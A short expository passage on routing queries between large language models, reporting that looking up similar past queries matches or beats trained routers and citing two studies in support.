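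Complex routers also have little advantage over looking up similar past queries and choosing the model that did best on them. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that this simple method matched or beat many trained routers. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that trained routers were hardly better at ranking the models for a given query, even on hard questions. For a developer with a fixed set of models, labeled queries similar to those users send are probably more useful than a more elaborate router.
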